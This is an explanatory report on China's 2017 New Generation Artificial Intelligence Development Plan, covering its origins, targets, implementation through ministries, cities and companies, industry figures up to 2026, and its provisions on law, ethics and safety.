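# China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan

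## What does the plan say, and where did it come from?

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (新一代人工智能发展规划, usually AIDP in English) is the Chinese government's national strategy for AI up to 2030. The State Council, China's cabinet, completed it on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July as document no. 35 of that year. It sets goals for 2020 and 2025, and aims for China's AI to reach a world-leading level by 2030. It covers basic research, chips, factories, hospitals, courts, policing, defence, schools and, more briefly, law, ethics and safety. The standard English version is *Full Translation*, which Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) published for DigiChina, a translation project then at the think tank New America and now at Stanford.

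A State Council plan is a set of directions to officials, not a law or a budget. The cover notice at the head of the Chinese text, *国务院关于印发新一代人工智能发展规划的通知* (2017), instructs every provincial government and ministry to carry the plan out conscientiously. Those bodies then write the detailed measures. The industry ministry, for example, issued a three-year action plan in December 2017, which Triolo and Kania, in *Translation*, describe as more immediate guidance with some concrete metrics. Local governments and companies also treat such plans as signals, and some act before the plans are official. Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund in June 2017, a month before the AIDP came out, according to AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030* (2017), a reprint of a New York Times report. So when the AIDP calls for a new kind of chip or a "smart court", that isn't evidence that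 the thing existed or that anybody had paid for it.

### From industrial policy to a national AI plan

China had policies that touched on AI well before the AIDP. Made in China 2025, a manufacturing programme of May 2015, aimed to have the country supply its own high-tech components and materials in ten industries. CNAS (2019), the Center for a New American Security in Washington, counts that programme and the AIDP as the core of China's AI strategy. The State Council's Internet Plus campaign, also from 2015, encouraged older industries to build on the internet and called for faster breakthroughs in core AI technology. In an interview with Zhejiang Online, *未来的15年到20年,将是人工智能的时代*, the AI scientist Li Deyi recalled that China's leader, Xi Jinping, had spoken about the rapid development of AI to the national academies of science and engineering in both 2014 and 2016.

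In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at the board game Go. Chinese researchers soon cited the match in policy proposals. Deng Zhidong, a professor at Tsinghua University, opened *关于发展我国人工智能技术与产业的建议* ("Suggestions for developing our country's AI technology and industry") with it (Deng, 2016). He did not think China was a technological generation behind. The search company Baidu, the speech-recognition company iFlytek and the Chinese University of Hong Kong were all doing serious deep-learning work, and China had some advantage in market size and government support.

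The organisation of research bothered Deng, who found it scattered, repetitive and driven by grants, with scientists chasing rankings and titles. He wanted Chinese counterparts to DARPA, the US military's research agency, and to Los Alamos National Laboratory, built with the resolve that had given China nuclear weapons and a satellite. He also wanted a "top-level design" for AI as a whole. He noted that the chairmen of Baidu and iFlytek were also using that year's sessions of the national legislature and its advisory body to press for AI to become a national strategy.

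The May 2016 programme was more modest. The *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was a programme for industry running to 2018. Its stated basis was the 2015 Internet Plus document, and it had nine groups of projects, including smart homes, self-driving cars, drones, security cameras, wearable devices and robots. The Wilson Center (2017) counted it as one of only two central development plans focused on AI before March 2017. The other, from April 2016, dealt with robots.

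Calls for a longer-term plan continued over the summer. In August 2016 Tan Tieniu, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, asked for one covering a decade or more, which he thought could give China a world-leading AI industry by 2025 (Xinhua, *Expert Calls for Long-term Blueprint for China's AI Industry*, 2016). The government had probably begun work on a plan by then. On 1 September the Chinese Academy of Engineering, the state's advisory body of senior engineers, held the founding meeting of an expert committee on what it called AI 2.0. The best record of the meeting is Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016), a short notice about one of the participants. According to the notice, the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) had commissioned the Academy to write a medium- and long-term strategy for leadership in AI by 2030, and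 "the governor of China", presumably a garbled reference to somebody at the top of the government, had approved the idea. The 2030 horizon and the ambition to lead were therefore in place more than ten months before the plan appeared.

MOST was an obvious choice for the work. It is a fairly small ministry, but it controls most of the central government's research money and had run earlier research programmes that fed into AI, as New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* explains. Experts from across the bureaucracy helped draft the plan, according to DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*, which would help explain why it covers subjects as varied as farms, courts and polar robots.

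The rest of the process was fairly public. In March 2017 the minister of science and technology, Wan Gang, announced that the government was drafting the plan and setting up a special fund, and expected to release the plan soon after that month's legislative session (Meng, 2017, *Beijing to release national artificial intelligence development plan*). The plan had still not been released on 29 June, when a report of a further announcement by Wan said only that it would come "soon" (Ma and Zhang, 2017, *China intending to take lead with national AI plan*). The South China Morning Post's *Beijing to set out artificial intelligence development plan up to 2030* reported that the draft was complete by then.

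### AI 2.0

The plan's ideas owe most to Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist at Zhejiang University and the Chinese Academy of Engineering. In December 2016 Pan published an article arguing that AI had entered a new stage, which he named AI 2.0. He began with earlier failures. Japan had spent $850 million by 1992 on a "fifth-generation" reasoning computer without solving the key technical problems. In the United States, researchers on the Cyc project had tried from 1984 to write down all of common sense by hand, but the project lost out to search engines and big data. Pan argued that such projects did not fit the information environment of their time, and that this environment drives AI forward more than research does. By 2016 phones, sensors and the internet had changed that environment by adding a third space, cyberspace, to the physical world and human society. This brought new kinds of data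 and new demands from cities, hospitals and factories.

From this Pan derived five directions for research:

- Big-data intelligence, which turns large amounts of data into usable knowledge. AlphaGo was one of his examples. Another was DeepMind's control of the cooling in Google's data centres.
- Crowd intelligence, in which many people and machines solve problems together over the internet. In the online game EyeWire, 165,000 volunteers from 145 countries helped to trace nerve cells in the retina.
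- Cross-media intelligence, which combines text, images, sound and video, much as a person uses several senses at once.
- Human-machine hybrid intelligence, where the two together do better than either alone, as with exoskeletons or surgical robots that work alongside a surgeon.
- Autonomous systems such as driverless vehicles and drones. Pan thought these a better bet than robots modelled on living bodies, most of which had failed in use, and particularly important for Chinese manufacturing.

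The plan's first target for 2020 is progress in the same five directions: big data intelligence, cross-media intelligence, crowd intelligence (DigiChina's translation has "swarm"), hybrid enhanced intelligence and autonomous intelligent systems. The phrase "new generation" also seems to come from this circle. In a January 2017 editorial, *Special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0*, Pan (2017) used "next-generation AI" and "AI 2.0" as two names for the same thing and introduced review papers on most of the directions. A call for research proposals under the plan, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020 年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, still used the five directions as its framework in 2020.

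Pan thought machines might surpass human intelligence in specialised fields, but were unlikely to do so in general intelligence within the next 60 years. That helps to explain why he emphasised combining people with machines. The State Council's version is a little bolder in places. It includes research on hybrid systems whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". The Chinese phrase now standard for artificial general intelligence (通用人工智能) also appears in an item on mathematical models in a box of research topics, but none of the plan's three deadlines concerns general intelligence.

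### How much did AlphaGo matter?

People often give AlphaGo much of the credit for the plan. There are two versions of this account, and one is better than the other.

Work on the plan began before AlphaGo came to China in May 2017 and beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked Go player, so the match can't have been the reason for starting. The expert committee had met the previous September, Pan's article had appeared five months before the match, and Wan Gang had announced the drafting in March. One version still ties the plan to the match, and in a book excerpt published by the Asia Society, the investor Kai-Fu Lee correctly points out that the plan followed less than two months after Ke resigned his last game. The defeat may have helped the plan's reception, and the Chinese authorities evidently thought it sensitive, since somebody blocked the live video at the last minute.

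The version about Lee Sedol is much more plausible. Two professors who had advised the government on AI told the New York Times, in the report that AI Business reprinted, that Lee's defeat had a "profound impact" on Chinese politicians. They compared it to Sputnik, the 1957 Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into spending on science. Quartz, summarising the same report, said more weakly that the Go defeats "played a role". Both professors are anonymous, and people who study AI had good reason to welcome a Sputnik moment. But the dates fit, since less than six months separated the match and the expert committee, and Deng's article, written at the time, is evidence that researchers were using the match to argue for a national strategy.

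Still, Made in China 2025, Internet Plus and Xi's 2014 speech all came before the match, and Baidu and iFlytek had commercial reasons to lobby regardless of the result. The plan's content doesn't look much like a response to Go either. AlphaGo is one example under one of Pan's five directions, and much of the rest, such as smart cities, intelligent manufacturing and knowledge engineering, continues work the Academy was already doing. The match probably raised the status of a policy that was already coming in some form, turning an industry programme under Internet Plus into a State Council strategy with a 2030 horizon. How much sooner the policy came as a result is guesswork, because the leadership's deliberations are not public.

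### The three steps

| By | Level of China's AI | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the world's most advanced | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | World-leading overall; a main world centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion |

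A trillion yuan was worth roughly $150 billion in 2017. The core industry has to grow by a little over 20% a year to get from each target to the next, which is fast but plausible for a young industry. The last column shows the larger targets for "related industries", those whose growth AI drives, which are to be ten times the size of the core by 2030. The State Council did not define either category when it set the targets, so the measured size of each depends a good deal on who does the counting.

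The other goals are even harder to measure, because the plan gives no criteria for "world-leading" or "major breakthroughs". The first step was also less ambitious than it sounds. The Internet Plus programme of May 2016 had already set goals of bringing Chinese AI level with the rest of the world and building several world-leading companies by 2018. The AIDP repeats both goals for 2020. Each step also includes a target for ethical norms and regulation, beginning with initial rules in some areas by 2020.

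### AI as national power

The plan opens with several pages on why AI deserves so much attention. They present AI as a general source of national strength, and the main theme is AI's "deep integration" with the economy, society and national defence.

The State Council began its case for the plan by describing AI as "a new focus of international competition" and observing that the main developed countries were issuing plans and competing over core technology, talent and standards. This was broadly accurate. The US government had published a strategic plan for AI research in October 2016, as the preface to Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) notes, while the Chinese experts were working on theirs. The drafters inferred that countries that have been behind have a chance to get ahead when a technology enters a new stage. China could build a "first-mover advantage" in AI if it acted early,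 whereas it had spent decades catching up in older technologies.

The plan also presents AI as a source of economic growth. It refers to the "new normal", the official phrase for an economy that had slowed after its boom years, and to arduous structural reform. AI was to supply new momentum by changing how firms produce, distribute and sell, and the drafters hoped for a growth cycle lasting a decade or even several decades. This hope rests on the idea of intelligentization (智能化), the spread of AI through the economy, government and armed forces. The plan treats intelligentization as the step after digitization and networking, and so as something that happens to every sector, including farming, logistics, finance and household appliances.

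The passages on society mix welfare with control, and the drafters seem to have seen little tension between the two. The plan says that China's population is ageing and that AI will make medicine, elderly care and education more precise. The same paragraph describes AI as a tool of "social governance", the official term for managing society and keeping it orderly. AI systems would give early warning of major events affecting infrastructure and public safety, and would "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner". The plan calls their role in maintaining social stability "irreplaceable".

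In the later, more specific section on public security, the State Council asked for police and security products that combine sensors, video analysis and biometric identification, for use in criminal investigation, counter-terrorism and the general management of public order. It also supported trial zones for AI-based public security in suitable neighbourhoods and cities. That request repeats the May 2016 programme almost word for word, so this part of the plan continued existing policy. The same section covers warning systems for contaminated food products, earthquakes and floods. Elsewhere, the plan proposes data platforms to help courts gather evidence and read case files, and a new kind of social credit system that combines AI with blockchain.

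The plan has a short section on defence under the policy of military-civil fusion, which means sharing technology, facilities and research between civilian and military users. AI would support command decisions, war-gaming and military equipment, and results from defence laboratories would be put to civilian use. The State Council wanted regular coordination between universities, research institutes, companies and the defence industry. It encouraged strong civilian research groups to join major defence projects in AI, and it asked for common technical standards so that civilian technology could enter military work quickly. The section's main provision is that research platforms built for civilian AI would also be open to military users. It contains no budgets or named weapons.

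### Weaknesses, and the role of the market

The AIDP is frank about where China stood in AI. It first lists the country's strengths: second place in the world in AI papers and patents, a leading position in speech and image recognition, abundant data and a huge market. It then admits that China lacked major original results and was well behind the developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips, key equipment and software. Chinese companies and institutes had not built products and platforms that the rest of the world depended on, and the country had far fewer top researchers than it needed. Wang Zhigang, the vice minister of science and technology, described the same weaknesses in an interview with Xinhua when the plan came out.

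Many of the measures address the weaknesses on that list. Universities were to set up AI degrees and institutes and admit more graduate students, and the government would recruit foreign scientists through Thousand Talents and similar programmes. The State Council also offered to help Chinese AI companies buy firms and open laboratories abroad, and invited foreign companies to do research in China. The government's approach in 2017 thus included a good deal of openness to the outside world, though it also wanted China to have its own technology.

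The plan contains two principles about who should lead AI development, and they are in slight tension. In one, the plan praises the socialist system's ability to concentrate resources on big undertakings. The other, which Creemers and colleagues translate as "Market-Dominant", gives companies the main role in choosing technical routes and setting product standards. Government remains responsible for planning, policy support, security, regulation and writing ethical rules. The funding section follows the second principle. It says that the market should lead investment with guidance from public funds, and that most of the new capital should come from venture investors, stock markets and funds led by large companies.

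In giving companies a leading role, the plan was partly describing what was already happening. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) remarked that, when the plan appeared, AI conferences were commonplace in China's big cities and mid-sized technology firms were showing off self-driving projects. The state was also involved in companies' research. In February 2017, five months before the plan, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, had said it would fund a national deep-learning laboratory, and it chose Baidu to develop it.

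## Who carried the plan out, and have its targets been met?

### The offices in Beijing

The State Council gave overall responsibility for carrying out the plan to an existing leading small group that oversaw reform of the science and technology system. Leading small groups bring together senior officials from rival ministries. Liu Yandong, the vice premier who had directed the drafting, took political charge of the work that followed. She had little background in technology, according to New America, and relied on the science agencies for the detail.

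An implementation office inside MOST handled the day-to-day work. Fifteen other ministries and agencies took part, and three organisations from the People's Liberation Army had seats. The office began in November 2017. CSET, citing state media and MOST's website, traces it to a kick-off meeting on 15 November, and USITO's *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*, a trade association's notice, reports its creation as news from that meeting. Paul Triolo and Jimmy Goodrich's New America essay gives November in a table but September in its text.

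Government bodies also competed for control of the office. In *Beijing's AI Strategy*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations a month after the plan came out, Laskai saw the plan partly as an attempt by MOST to win back control of high-tech policy from other ministries and the academies. But the NDRC had stronger policy tools. Together with the finance ministry, it handles long-range planning and investment in high technology, and it can give companies grants quickly. Its support list for 2018 had 14 AI projects, including Alibaba's "city brain" and a data-centre chip from Cambricon, a spin-off from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. MOST's own major AI research project was small compared with what local governments were spending. The 2020 call for proposals, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020 年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, offered 560 million yuan (about $80 million) for 22 research tasks. In three of the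 four research areas, applicants had to find at least one or two yuan elsewhere for each yuan of central money.

At the November meeting MOST also announced a Strategic Advisory Committee of 27 people under Pan Yunhe. Sixteen other members were academicians, and five came from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, iFlytek and the chip start-up Horizon Robotics. Several had military links. Lü Yueguang, from the army, worked on military-civil fusion, Liu Zhong came from the National University of Defense Technology, and Wu Manqing specialised in defence electronics. It's hard to tell how much the committee mattered. CSET found Chinese media reports of only one other event that all its members attended, a work conference in February 2019.

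The same four large companies became the first "national team". MOST assigned each a field in which to build an open platform, with data and software that smaller firms could use: self-driving cars for Baidu, smart cities for Alibaba, medical imaging for Tencent and speech for iFlytek. SenseTime joined in 2018 for computer vision, and by August 2019 there were 15 platforms. DigiChina's *Drafting China’s National AI Team for Governance* (2019) explains that, in return, the government opened up places and data that private firms could not normally reach. This access, which was probably more valuable than the title, included space for Baidu to test its cars, public medical data for Tencent, and entry to the courts for iFlytek and to surveillance systems for SenseTime. The original four were already working in their assigned fields, and DigiChina thought that such platforms would likely have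 appeared without central planning.

Other ministries also wrote plans. The industry ministry's action plan for 2018–2020, which Triolo and Kania translated, is the one with targets that an engineer could test. By 2020, Chinese speech recognition was to reach an average accuracy of 96%, facial recognition was to be right more than 90% of the time in complex moving scenes, and a neural-network chip for data centres was to perform 128 trillion operations a second. Smart televisions were to make up more than 90% of the television market, which suggests that the ministry defined AI broadly.

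The Chinese Ministry of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education* (2018) is much vaguer. It encourages universities to set up AI schools and institutes, produce textbooks and combine AI with other subjects ("AI + X"), so that by 2030 universities will be the main force behind China's position as a world centre of AI innovation. Teachers were in short supply, and Triolo and Goodrich counted fewer than a dozen Chinese universities with advanced AI programmes in early 2018.

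### From the plan to a project in Nanjing

Most of the activity was supposed to happen outside these offices. The analyst Matt Sheehan explains how in MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018). He contrasts AI with China's high-speed railways, which central officials designed and state-owned companies largely built. He argues that the AIDP works more as a "wish list" than as a plan.

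In rough outline, the State Council publishes a list of hundreds of things it wants, from maritime robots to smart parcel sorting. The Communist Party evaluates local officials and promotes the successful ones, so ambitious mayors use prominent State Council documents to judge what will look good. They pick items that suit their cities and support them, mainly with subsidies, public contracts and demonstration projects. Companies gain customers and data, and some thrive. If enough of these local efforts work, together they achieve the national goal.

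The results varied widely in Sheehan's examples. The police in Changping, a district of Beijing, spent 2.75 million yuan on software for tracking people through security cameras. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund, about fourteen times what MOST offered in its 2020 research call, and offered each firm that moved in 5 million yuan in research subsidies. Sheehan expected waste and corruption worth tens of billions of dollars and thought the officials involved expected it too. He noted exceptions in chip development and military projects, which the central government ran in a more top-down way. He thought the method suited the plan's industry targets better than its scientific ones, because subsidies can help spread a technology that already works but can't reliably produce discoveries.

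The link to promotion is an inference, since the Party doesn't publish how it scores officials. Still, it explains why cities with no particular strength in AI wanted an AI park.

Triolo and Goodrich put more weight on companies, arguing that the government was joining a private boom that had started well before July 2017. They cited an estimate by the data firm CB Insights that Chinese start-ups took 48% of the world's equity investment in AI in 2017, against 38% for American ones. Deals had already picked up early that year. They credited the boom first to the big internet companies, which had data and practical uses for it, and then to entrepreneurs, many with a foreign education. They also thought it very likely that Chinese companies together spent more on AI research than the government did, though the government publishes no total. Earlier national campaigns for the internet of things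 and for big data had faded, and Triolo and Goodrich were not sure this one would do better.

Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, rejects the "top-down" picture altogether, arguing that Beijing took up what the provinces were already doing and called it a national strategy. Fourteen provinces issued 20 AI plans between them in 2015 and 2016, before the AIDP. All 14 issued more after it, but Zeng argues that many of these were old projects that provinces had relabelled to attract central support.

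This corrects a common mistake, but Zeng overstates his case. He counts early plans too generously, including a Guangdong plan of February 2016 that was about intelligent manufacturing, which overlaps with AI but isn't the same thing. The national plan also doesn't seem to have come mainly from the provinces. At a briefing in July 2017, Li Meng, a vice minister of science and technology, said it grew out of a proposal that Xu Kuangdi and other academicians had made a year earlier (State Council Information Office 2017). Zeng's evidence doesn't really conflict with Sheehan's account, because provincial governments that relabel old robot programmes as AI are responding to what Beijing rewards.

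Zeng is more persuasive about the lack of coordination between provinces. Provinces offered similar subsidies to attract the same companies and the same few experts. Eleven provinces set 2020 targets for the core AI industry that totaled 344 billion yuan, more than twice the national target. Shanghai's and Sichuan's targets alone were enough to meet it. The subsidies also gave companies a reason to call themselves AI companies. Zeng quotes a Deloitte report in which the share of fake AI companies was "90% or even 99%". That figure is too imprecise to use as a statistic, but it is a good reason to be careful with any count of Chinese AI firms.

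### Has the industry reached its targets?

By official figures, China's core AI industry in 2025 was three times the size the plan had set for that year, and had already passed the target for 2030. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) reported that the industry minister, Li Lecheng, put the industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, spread over 6,200 companies.

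It is hard to work out what the 1.2 trillion yuan includes and what to compare it with. Laskai put the industry at around 10 billion yuan in 2017, while Xinhua's *Output of China's AI industry to reach 160b yuan by 2020* (2018) cited a conference document that put it at more than 70 billion that year. Depending on the baseline, the industry has grown about 120-fold or about 17-fold. Zeng collected forecasts for 2020 that ranged from 40 billion to 160 billion yuan, most of them far below the target of 150 billion. These forecasts can't show whether China met its first target, but observers at the time clearly did not take it for granted.

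At the 2017 briefing, Li Meng came close to defining the core when he listed the new industries that AI itself had created. They included facial recognition and smart robots, but also intelligent vehicles, "smart terminals" and components for the internet of things. It is unclear whether that list covers phone makers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, uses a scheme that runs from computing infrastructure through models to applications in particular industries. In Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026), CAICT gives the same 1.2 trillion yuan for the "AI industry" as a whole, with applications making up 55% of the chain. The AIDP was supposed to separate the core from the industries that AI merely drives, and a large applications segment makes the two harder to distinguish.

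Excluding all applications would reduce CAICT's total to roughly 540 billion yuan. That is still above the 2025 target of 400 billion, but only about half the 2030 target. So China has probably met the 2025 target on most reasonable definitions. Whether it has met the 2030 target depends on how much of the applications segment counts as core industry.

Local figures are another reason for caution. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City”* (2025) values the capital's core AI industries at nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024 and calls this half of the national total, which implies a total of about 700 billion. CAICT's growth rate of 40% implies about 860 billion for the same year. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) puts the city's AI industry above 550 billion yuan in 2025. Together the two cities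 would account for about three quarters of the 2025 national total, even using Beijing's 2024 figure, which leaves surprisingly little for Shenzhen, Hangzhou and the rest of the country. The cities may well be counting more generously than the ministry, as the provinces did with their targets for 2020.

### Is China's AI "world-leading"?

The plan aimed for China to be world-leading in parts of AI by 2025 and in AI as a whole by 2030. Progress so far varies a lot between parts of the field.

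**Models.** China does best in open models, which anyone can download and run. Li Lecheng said in March 2026 that China had ranked first in the world in downloads of open-source models over the past year. Chinese organisations had released 1,509 of the world's 3,755 large models by July 2025, according to China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025), though that count treats obscure models the same as good ones. The most capable models at the end of 2026 are still American. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on China's new Five-Year Plan, the economist Martin Chorzempa summarises the usual view that Chinese labs are fast followers that concentrate on spreading open models. Being a fast follower would meet the 2025 goal but not the 2030 one.

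**Chips.** In 2018 Triolo and Goodrich found that the big Chinese technology companies ran their AI on foreign chips, and that China had no serious competitor in graphics processors, the chips most used to train AI. From 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced semiconductors. This left Chinese AI companies short of computing power but gave Chinese chip designers a large market with less foreign competition. Cambricon, whose products were still experimental in 2018, came first in a ranking of Chinese AI companies published in January 2026, and chip firms took seven of the top ten places. Xinhua's *China's AI chip firms lead 2025 top 50 ranking* (2026) reports that Rupert Hoogewerf, who compiled the ranking, partly credited the American restrictions.

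State support has also grown. Charles Sun, in the DigiChina forum, describes a proposed 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and electricity subsidies that reportedly halve power costs for some data centres using Chinese AI chips. The US government has since allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, expects the Chinese government to use such chips for the most demanding work while domestic firms catch up. In December 2026 Wei Wei, an industry ministry official, was still promising to push for breakthroughs in high-end chips and underlying algorithms (Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026)), two of the weaknesses that Li Meng admitted to in 2017.

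**Research and talent.** Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager, points out in the same forum that state universities and institutes produce a much greater share of breakthroughs in China than in the United States. Companies, which know the market, often fail to adopt them. The new Five-Year Plan gives companies a larger say in national research, which Murphy takes as an admission that the problem is getting worse. Progress on talent is harder to judge because nobody has defined a world-leading supply of it. Zeng cites a 2018 estimate that China's AI industry was short of more than 5 million qualified workers. The success of Chinese models since then suggests that the best labs can find the people they need, but it gives little indication of whether hospitals and factories can.

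Adoption is probably China's strongest claim after open models. Robotaxis had spread to more than 20 Chinese cities by March 2026, against six American cities with permission for commercial service, according to the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang. MOST had assigned self-driving to Baidu. In manufacturing, Li Lecheng said that more than 30% of firms above a modest size had adopted AI by the end of 2025, though "adopted" could mean anything from one camera on a production line to a fully automated plant. China trails the United States in cloud computing, the easiest way for an ordinary business to use AI. CAICT puts cloud utilisation at about 28% in China and roughly 60% in the United States.

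### AI Plus and the new Five-Year Plan

The AIDP's 2030 goals still stand, but newer documents now guide most of China's AI policy. The State Council's AI Plus programme of August 2025 focuses mainly on use, with targets for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and to be everywhere by 2035. Arcesati reads these percentages as signals to officials and firms about where to focus, much as Sheehan read the 2017 wish list.

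Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, agrees about the method but doubts that it will work this time. When China spread mobile payments and food delivery in the 2010s, the technology already worked and venture capital was plentiful. Fitting AI into a hospital takes months or years of further development, which someone has to fund. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell to $4.7 billion in the second quarter of 2025, the lowest in a decade, and many local governments are in debt. Some of the money has since come from elsewhere. Triolo, in the DigiChina forum, lists stock market flotations by chip designers and by the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax, as well as a sharp rise in bank lending to technology firms. But the flotations pay for building chips and models and do little to fund the work of fitting AI into hospitals, so Singer's objection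 still has force.

The Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030, which the legislature took up in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, by Chorzempa's count, compared with six in the previous plan. It calls for very large computing clusters and government purchases of computing services, and it cautiously encourages researchers to "explore" general-purpose AI. It is also meant to correct a side effect of the wish-list method. Kendra Schaefer explains in the forum that local governments had raced to build data centres to meet their digital targets, often without enough demand or power for them. Under the new plan, they are to coordinate what they build, and a national network is to send computing work to centres with spare capacity so that scarce chips don't sit idle.

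The lead within the government also seems to have moved away from MOST. In 2017 a MOST vice minister presented the AIDP to the press. Now the NDRC speaks for AI Plus, and the industry ministry announces the size of the AI industry. This fits the change of emphasis from research to deployment, though MOST may well still control research funding.

On 3 November 2026 the NDRC told reporters that China leads the world in the speed of AI's development and the scale of its use. People's Daily Online's *中国、AIの発展速度と応用規模で世界をリード* (2026) mostly gives totals as evidence: over 10,000 advanced smart factories, more than 8,000 local clinics and hospitals connected to an AI service for reading medical scans, and AI agents that review contracts and assess insurance claims. The claim about scale is plausible for a country with so many factories and clinics, but supporting the claim about speed would require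 comparable figures from other countries and from earlier years. Arcesati suggests the harder test of whether output per worker rises in industries that have adopted AI.

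## What did the plan promise on law, ethics and safety, and what followed?

The State Council gave its law and ethics targets the same three deadlines as its industry targets. By 2020 China was to have initial ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas of AI. By 2025 it was to have the beginnings of a general system of AI laws and ethical norms, and the ability to assess and control AI security. By 2030 that system was to be more complete. The plan set no number or test for any of these targets, so publishing a short statement of principles could count towards the 2020 target.

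### The guarantee measures

Most of the detail is in a chapter called "guarantee measures" (保障措施), which also covers tax breaks, patents and job training. Its first heading promises laws and ethical norms "that promote the development of AI", and the drafters do seem to have wanted rules that would speed up its use. They called for early safety rules for self-driving cars and service robots, which were already fairly close to practical use, to "lay a legal foundation for the rapid application of new technology" (translation by Creemers and colleagues). This is sensible enough, since few companies will deploy driverless cars before they know who is liable for a crash.

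The plan called for research on civil and criminal liability, and for a system of traceability and accountability to connect any harm to somebody responsible for it. The Chinese text also asks for clarity about AI's "legal subject" (法律主体), meaning whoever holds the rights and duties. It leaves open whether a machine could be such a subject, an ambiguity lost in the English version, which translates the term as "main body of AI". The plan also called for a code of conduct for people who design AI products, and for researchers to develop an ethical framework for humans and machines working together and plans for emergencies.

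The plan proposed supervision at two levels, holding designers accountable and monitoring products in use. It called for systematic testing methods, a shared test platform and security certification, with attention to a system's complexity, uncertainty and interpretability (how well people can understand why it does what it does). This was fairly far-sighted for 2017. But the State Council didn't say which agency would run the tests or what would happen to a product that failed. It was more definite that officials should guide public opinion to deal with the ethical and legal challenges.

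### What 安全 covers

The plan calls for AI development to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". The first word, 安全 (*anquan*), means both safety and security. A Chinese official can use the word for the safety of people around a robot, the protection of a network from hackers, or the security of the state. The translators had to choose a meaning each time, so the English text has "safety risks" in one passage and "security assessment" in another, though the Chinese word is the same.

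The plan's list of possible harms includes changes in employment, violations of privacy, trouble for international norms, and damage to economic security and social stability. Its measures on supervision begin with national security and state secrets, then list jobs as the near-term concern and social ethics as the long-term one. Officials still link AI to state security. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks.

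Little of this resembles the later worry that people might lose control of AI systems. The closest match is "robot alienation" (机器人异化), which the plan lists, without defining it, as an example of a major problem that all countries share. 异化 is the standard Chinese translation of Marx's "alienation", in which people's own creations come to dominate them, so the drafters may well have had in mind robots that turn against their makers. Or they may have meant something vaguer about human relations with machines. The measures on testing, interpretability and emergencies would also be useful against loss of control, whatever their original purpose.

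In the plan, however, "controllable" mostly refers to a government managing a technology and its effects on society. The passage on supervision calls on officials to keep *the development of AI* within safe and controllable limits. None of the safety provisions covers a system that resists correction or pursues its own goals, although the research chapter calls for hybrid systems that might exceed human intelligence.

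China's legislators did hear about such fears in 2018, when Tan Tieniu, who had called for a long-term AI plan in 2016, lectured to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. His list of AI's possible social problems began with "loss of control over security" (Tan, 2018, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*). He also described a "devil camp" that considered AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but he presented it as one of two opposing camps and thought that general AI was still at its starting phase.

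The State Council wanted tougher punishment for abusing data and violating privacy, but it also wanted AI to track the public's mood and help the police identify people. The drafters didn't acknowledge any conflict between these aims. The punishments come in a passage about self-discipline in the AI industry, which suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly of privacy from companies. Nothing in the plan's guarantee measures limits what the police may collect.

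### Principles from MOST, rules from the internet regulator

The first step came from MOST's side of the government. In 2019 the plan's implementation office set up a national expert committee on AI governance, led by Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University. On 17 June, after asking for suggestions online, the committee published *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), eight non-binding principles for "developing responsible AI". They include fairness, respect for privacy, shared responsibility and "agile governance", and 安全 appears again, in "safe and controllable". In September 2021 the committee published a longer set of ethical norms, also non-binding, under which people should be able to stop an AI system at any time.

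China's later work on AI law, ethics and safety came directly from the plan, as Wu, Huang and Gong (2020) describe in *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*. They add that Chinese principles looked much like those in other countries, but the techniques needed to enforce them, such as rigorous testing and methods for explaining a model's decisions, were not mature enough for wide commercial use.

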